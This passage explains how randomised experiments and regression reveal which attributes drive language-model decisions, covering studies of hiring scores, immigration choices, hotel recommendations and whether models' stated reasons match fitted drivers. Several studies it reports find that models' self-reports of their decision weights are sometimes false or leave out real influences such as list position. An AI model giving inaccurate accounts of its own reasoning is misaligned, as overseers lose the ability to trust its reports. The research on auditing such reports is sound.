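In real applications, people with a master's degree may also have better-known employers and better-written CVs, so a regression can't easily tell which of these the model responds to. Random values remove the correlation. Let f(1, u) be the model's output for a text in which the candidate has a master's degree, and f(0, u) its output for the same text without the degree, where u stands for everything else in the text. If a coin toss decides who gets the degree, u has the same distribution in both groups. Apart from sampling error,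 the difference between the two groups' average outputs is therefore

average of [f(1, u) − f(0, u)]

over all the texts. When the attributes are independent, this is also the least-squares factor. It is a causal effect, namely the average change in the output from editing that one detail. The model doesn't need to be linear, because the factor averages whatever effects the degree has in different texts.

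Political scientists run the same kind of experiment on voters and call this quantity the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives the standard assumptions for estimating it. The recorded answer must be the one the profile produces, earlier tasks must not influence later ones, and the order of the profiles within a task must not matter. Starting a fresh conversation for each task satisfies the second assumption, which is hard to guarantee with people. The third often fails for language models, so experimenters randomise the order.

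*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines an attribute's effect relative to a particular joint distribution of the other attributes. Suppose a degree adds one point for candidates with one year of experience and nothing for candidates with nine. If half the invented candidates have one year and half have nine, the factor for a degree is 0.5. If one in ten real applicants has one year and the rest have nine, the average effect among real applicants is 0.1.

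Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, deliberately accept this loss of realism because they want to isolate the model's decision logic rather than represent real applicants. The design can also hide part of an attribute's effect. If a CV doesn't mention education, a model may guess it from other details, such as the candidate's name. If every CV states a randomly chosen degree, the factor for the name excludes any effect the name would have through such guesses. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) calls the result a controlled effect, as opposed to a total effect, and proposes a second experiment to measure what respondents infer from one attribute about another. A factor of zero for names is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats names on CVs that contain less information.

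### How Gemini scored freelancers

Hoffmann and her co-authors work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model already in use on the platform, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely a client was to hire a given web developer. They combined the values of ten attributes into 10,800 invented profiles and paired each with 16 project briefs, which gave 172,800 pairs. Using every combination serves the same purpose as drawing profiles at random, because each value of one attribute appears equally often with each value of the others. The values they list would give 21,600 profiles, however, so some combinations are apparently missing. The model scored each pair three times, and the scores differed for only 2.48% of pairs.

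The regression models the average score using yes/no variables that indicate how a candidate differs from a reference candidate. The reference candidate is a European man with a master's degree and a strong reputation on the platform, whose skills, experience and daily rate match the brief.

| Departure from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
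| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| One completed project only | −0.56 |
| Prefers remote work when the brief requires presence | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Closely related technical skills | −0.3 |
| More experience than required | +0.07 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| Female name | +0.002 |
| Arabic name | +0.001 |

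It was important to give each daily rate its own column. The score falls whether a freelancer asks for more or less than the client offers, so a single factor for the rate could have been close to zero.

The linear fit has an R² of 0.90 against the model's scores. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, so the typical error is about 1.3 × √0.10 ≈ 0.4 points. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a random forest on the same attributes, which reached an R² of 0.93 on its own training data, and they conclude that the scoring is largely additive. The linear fit's R² supports this, but a higher R² than the forest's is possible. The model gives each pair almost the same score every time, so a table listing every pair's score would have an R² close to 1. Up to a tenth of the variance could therefore come from interactions and differences between the briefs.

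To compare groups, Hoffmann and her co-authors added columns that multiply each attribute by the candidate's gender, ethnicity or education. An Arabic name lowers the score of an otherwise perfect candidate by 0.026. It also reduces the penalty for inexperience by 0.071 and increases the penalty for having no reputation by 0.068. Women start from the same baseline as men, but the model penalises them more for low rates and less for high ones. Hoffmann and her co-authors say the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. This overstates the effects, since 0.071 is about 3% of the penalty for inexperience.

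The results of additional tests are more worrying. Names and education carried more weight when the model ranked three candidates instead of scoring them one by one. In a second occupation, writing for search engines, the model gave women significantly lower scores on average.

The paper also describes how to compare the model with human recruiters, but doesn't report such an experiment. Recruiters would rate the same profiles, knowing that they are invented. The platform would then use their ratings to recommend real freelancers to them, so they would benefit from answering honestly. Running the same regression on their ratings would produce a second set of factors. Any difference between the two sets could not be due to different applicant pools, because the profiles would be identical.

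### When the output is a choice

Least squares works well for scores. If the model chooses between two options, A and B, logistic regression is usually the better way to estimate its weights:

log-odds of choosing A = w₀ + w₁d₁ + … + wₚdₚ

Here d₁ is A's value on the first attribute minus B's, and w₀ captures any preference for whichever option is labeled A. The logistic curve reflects the fact that an extra advantage can change a close decision but hardly affects a clear one. With more than two options, the multinomial logit computes a weighted sum s for each one, and the probability of choosing an option is its eˢ divided by the total of eˢ over all options.

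Least squares on choices coded as 0 and 1 is still useful for estimating average effects in percentage points. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) had twelve language models repeatedly recommend one of five invented hotels. Across the models, a top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 points, a high price lowered it by 30.0, and an environmental certificate raised it by 11.6. Management replies to reviews made no detectable difference.

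Average effects are also easier to compare between models. A logistic factor is the weight of an attribute divided by the amount of randomness in the choices, so if the randomness doubles, every factor halves even though the model's priorities are unchanged. Randomness shrinks average effects too, but they still show, in percentage points, how much an attribute changes how often the model picks an option.

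An immigration study shows why this matters. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 10,000 pairs of invented applicants for admission to the United States, modelled on an earlier experiment with people. They fitted a multinomial logit with nine attributes to each set of choices. These are some of the factors, with the reference value in brackets:

| Applicant | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
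|---|---|---|---|
| Has a contract with a US employer (will look for work) | 0.61 | 2.37 | 4.39 |
| Doctor (janitor) | 0.74 | 1.95 | 2.68 |
| Once entered without authorisation (never visited) | −0.59 | −0.73 | −3.80 |
| Used an interpreter (fluent English) | −0.84 | −2.01 | −1.96 |
| Spoke broken English (fluent English) | −0.33 | −2.34 | −1.87 |
| From Iraq (India) | −0.63 | −0.09 | 0.36 |

Job plans were the most important attribute for all three. If two applicants differ only in that one once entered without authorisation, the factors imply that people choose that applicant 36% of the time and GPT-4 does so about 2% of the time.

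Mao and Zhao conclude that the language models favour specialised occupations more than people do. But most of GPT-4's factors are larger in magnitude than the human ones, probably in part because the human data combine many respondents who disagree with each other. For people, being a doctor counts 1.2 times as much as having a job contract, but for GPT-4 it counts only 0.6 times as much. Differences in sign or order are safer to interpret, because rescaling can't produce them. People marked applicants down more for using an interpreter than for speaking broken English, while GPT-3.5 did the opposite. People also favoured Indians over Iraqis, while GPT-4 slightly favoured Iraqis. The study left out interactions between factors, although some appeared in the models' answers to questions about how they decide.

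### Models trained to hold known weights

The true weights behind GPT-4's choices are unknown, so we can't directly check whether a regression has found them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training known weights into models. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without including the weights in the training data.

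The fine-tuned models then made 50 new choices for each character, and a logistic regression on these choices estimated the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated with the instilled weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations are below 1 perhaps because the models learned the weights imperfectly, because 50 choices give a noisy estimate, or both.

In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table shows how closely the stated weights correlated with the fitted ones.

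| Stated weights compared with fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning to choose | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Characters never seen in training, before the further training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after the further training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row rules out common sense as an explanation, because the original models could have guessed that most people like high ceilings just as well as the fine-tuned ones. The researchers further trained the models on the correct weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The last two rows show that this training also improved reports of preferences that nobody had instilled, so it did more than help the models report memorised weights. The highest correlation the paper cites for people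 reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for only 29% of the variance in the fitted ones. Noise in the fitted weights lowers this figure, so the models' reports are probably somewhat more accurate than it suggests. How the models produce these reports is also unclear. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out, as do Plunkett and his co-authors, that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about each character's preferences, which the model later retrieves without monitoring its decision. An accurate report is useful to someone who only wants to know the weights, however the model produced it.

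### Stated reasons and fitted drivers

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied preferences that models already had. Each problem offered two options described by four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Similar problems dealt with public policy and software. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model chose an option and named the most important attribute for that choice. The study tested four models, each with less and with more reasoning.

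For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to answers on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its factor times the difference between the options on that attribute. They call the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice its driver. Suppose the factor is 1.0 per step for efficacy and 0.7 for safety, and option A is one step better on efficacy and two steps better on safety. Efficacy then contributes 1.0 and safety 1.4, so safety is the driver even though efficacy has the larger factor.

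The regressions predicted 80.4% of the new choices, compared with 69.2% for giving all four attributes equal weight and 63.4% for choosing the option that is better on more attributes. The models' inconsistency limits how much better any prediction could be. Two answers to the same problem, possibly with the attributes or options in a different order, agreed 73.3% of the time. If a model picks its favoured option with probability p, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.733 when p is about 0.84. A rule that gives one answer per problem could therefore be right at most about 84% of the time, which is close to the regressions' result.

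The attribute the model named matched the fitted driver in 61.0% of cases. The rate ranged from 37% on software for GPT-5-nano to 85% on policy for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning. The overall rate was almost the same, 61.3%, when the model rated, in a separate conversation, how decisive each attribute was.

The scoring rule understates how often the stated reason matches the driver. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its driver is an attribute that favours the option the model rejected, and a model would rarely give that as the reason for its choice. If matches occur only when the predicted choice is right, the stated reason matches the driver in 61.0/80.4 = 76% of those cases. Many of the remaining mismatches occur when the two largest contributions are similar. In another analysis, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the model chose. The stated reason and driver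 then disagreed in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the two largest contributions were most similar, and in 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

Freedman and Toni also checked whether a different surrogate would change the result. The first alternative let a two-step advantage count for more or less than twice a one-step advantage. The second estimated a separate probability for each combination of differences and used the first where data were scarce.

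| Surrogate | Choices predicted | Stated reason matches driver |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Separate factors for one and two steps | 80.5% | 60.9% |
| Separate probability for each combination | 80.6% | 60.5% |

The weighted sum picked the same driver as the first alternative in 96% of cases and as the second in 93%. This is good evidence that curved effects don't explain the mismatches, but weaker evidence about interactions, because many combinations had little training data. A separate test with six attributes of hospital security plans gave similar results, with 85% and 89% of two models' choices predicted and 64% and 56% of their stated reasons matching.

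As a further check, they replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. The models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, and the regression identified it as the driver in at most 1.6%.

### Position, wording, noise and context

Some things that affect a language model's choice are not attributes of the options. Baig and colleagues randomised each hotel's position in the list and found that being listed first helped a hotel about as much as a $12 cut in its nightly price. For one model, the advantage was roughly ten times as large. Because the order was random, position couldn't distort the estimates for the other factors, as a missing attribute can. Length, formatting and writing style may also affect the choice, but experimenters can only randomise the features they think of.

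The weights can also depend on the instructions. Gemini's weights changed when it ranked candidates instead of scoring them, and the hiring study used only one wording for its main task. Asking for a "hiring probability" could have led the model to consider whether the freelancer would accept the job. The hotel results held across nine paraphrases of the request, but that is little evidence about other tasks. A simple precaution is to test several wordings and fit the factors separately for each.

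Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text can get different answers. Repeating each query and averaging the answers reduces this noise. Comparing models also requires estimating how different their factors would look if their priorities were the same. *JudgeProfile* (2026) did this for 19 language models that judge other models' answers. It fitted a logistic regression on 87 attributes to each judge's verdicts. It then simulated verdicts from judges with identical weights, refitted the regressions, and used the similarity of the resulting factors as a benchmark for the real ones.

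A model can follow different rules in different contexts. In the hotel study, price mattered most when the traveller was a family on a budget, and the small penalty for belonging to a chain disappeared for business travellers. Gemini penalised inexperience more when the client was a large company. A single regression averages over such contexts, but adding product columns or fitting separate regressions can show the differences if the experiment varies the context. Neither method can show how the model behaves in contexts the experiment leaves out. For example, if a model followed one rule for tidy invented profiles and another for real CVs, testing more invented profiles would not reveal the difference.

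### False self-report or poor surrogate?

Suppose a model's stated main reason is safety, but the regression gives efficacy the largest weight. The model's report may be wrong, or the regression may misdescribe how the model decides. The correlation between stated and fitted weights can't distinguish these cases, because errors in either set of weights lower it.

Honest reports can look false if the attributes are measured poorly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated reasons for preferring one AI response to another with measured features of the responses, and found a standardised association of only 0.031. But people's reasons were strongly associated (0.55) with their own ratings of the responses on the same attributes. People may have been responding to a quality that the measurements missed. They may also have adjusted their ratings to fit their reasons.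 Poor measurement is less of a problem in Freedman and Toni's experiment, because the text itself states that a drug's safety is "medium".

Changing the text is a more direct test. For three combinations of model and theme, Freedman and Toni took the 314 cases where the model's stated reason differed from the fitted driver, and removed one or the other from the description of both options. Removing the fitted driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated reason changed it in 36.0%. When they instead set the attribute to "medium" for both options, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%. The regression was therefore right more often than the model's own report, but not always. Some of these choices would have changed even if the researchers had only repeated the question.

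For a single attribute, a randomised experiment can provide this evidence without a surrogate. The effect of list position on hotel recommendations is an average difference between randomly formed groups, so it exists whether or not the models combine attributes by a weighted sum. The models almost never mentioned position among their reasons, so their stated reasons left out a real influence. Overall, the rank correlation between the attributes they cited and the measured effects ranged from 0.59 to 0.85.

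The test is even clearer when the weights are instilled, because the researcher knows what the regression should find. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the earlier training on open models from the Qwen3 family and tracked one with 32 billion parameters during training. At an early checkpoint, the weights fitted to its choices correlated at 0.82 with the instilled weights, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the fitted ones. A poor surrogate can't explain most of that gap, so the reports were false. After more training on choices alone, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never reported their weights accurately.

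Atkinson and colleagues then looked inside the networks for differences between models that report their preferences accurately and models that don't. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of one new character. Both models in a pair chose in line with the instilled preference weights (a correlation of at least 0.9), but only one reported those weights accurately. For each model, the researchers measured how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to making choices and to reporting preferences. The two patterns were more similar in the models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices.

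The test can be run without reading the reports, but it requires access to the network's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. The difference in similarity could also partly reflect the amount of earlier training, because all the accurate models started from the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the early checkpoint.
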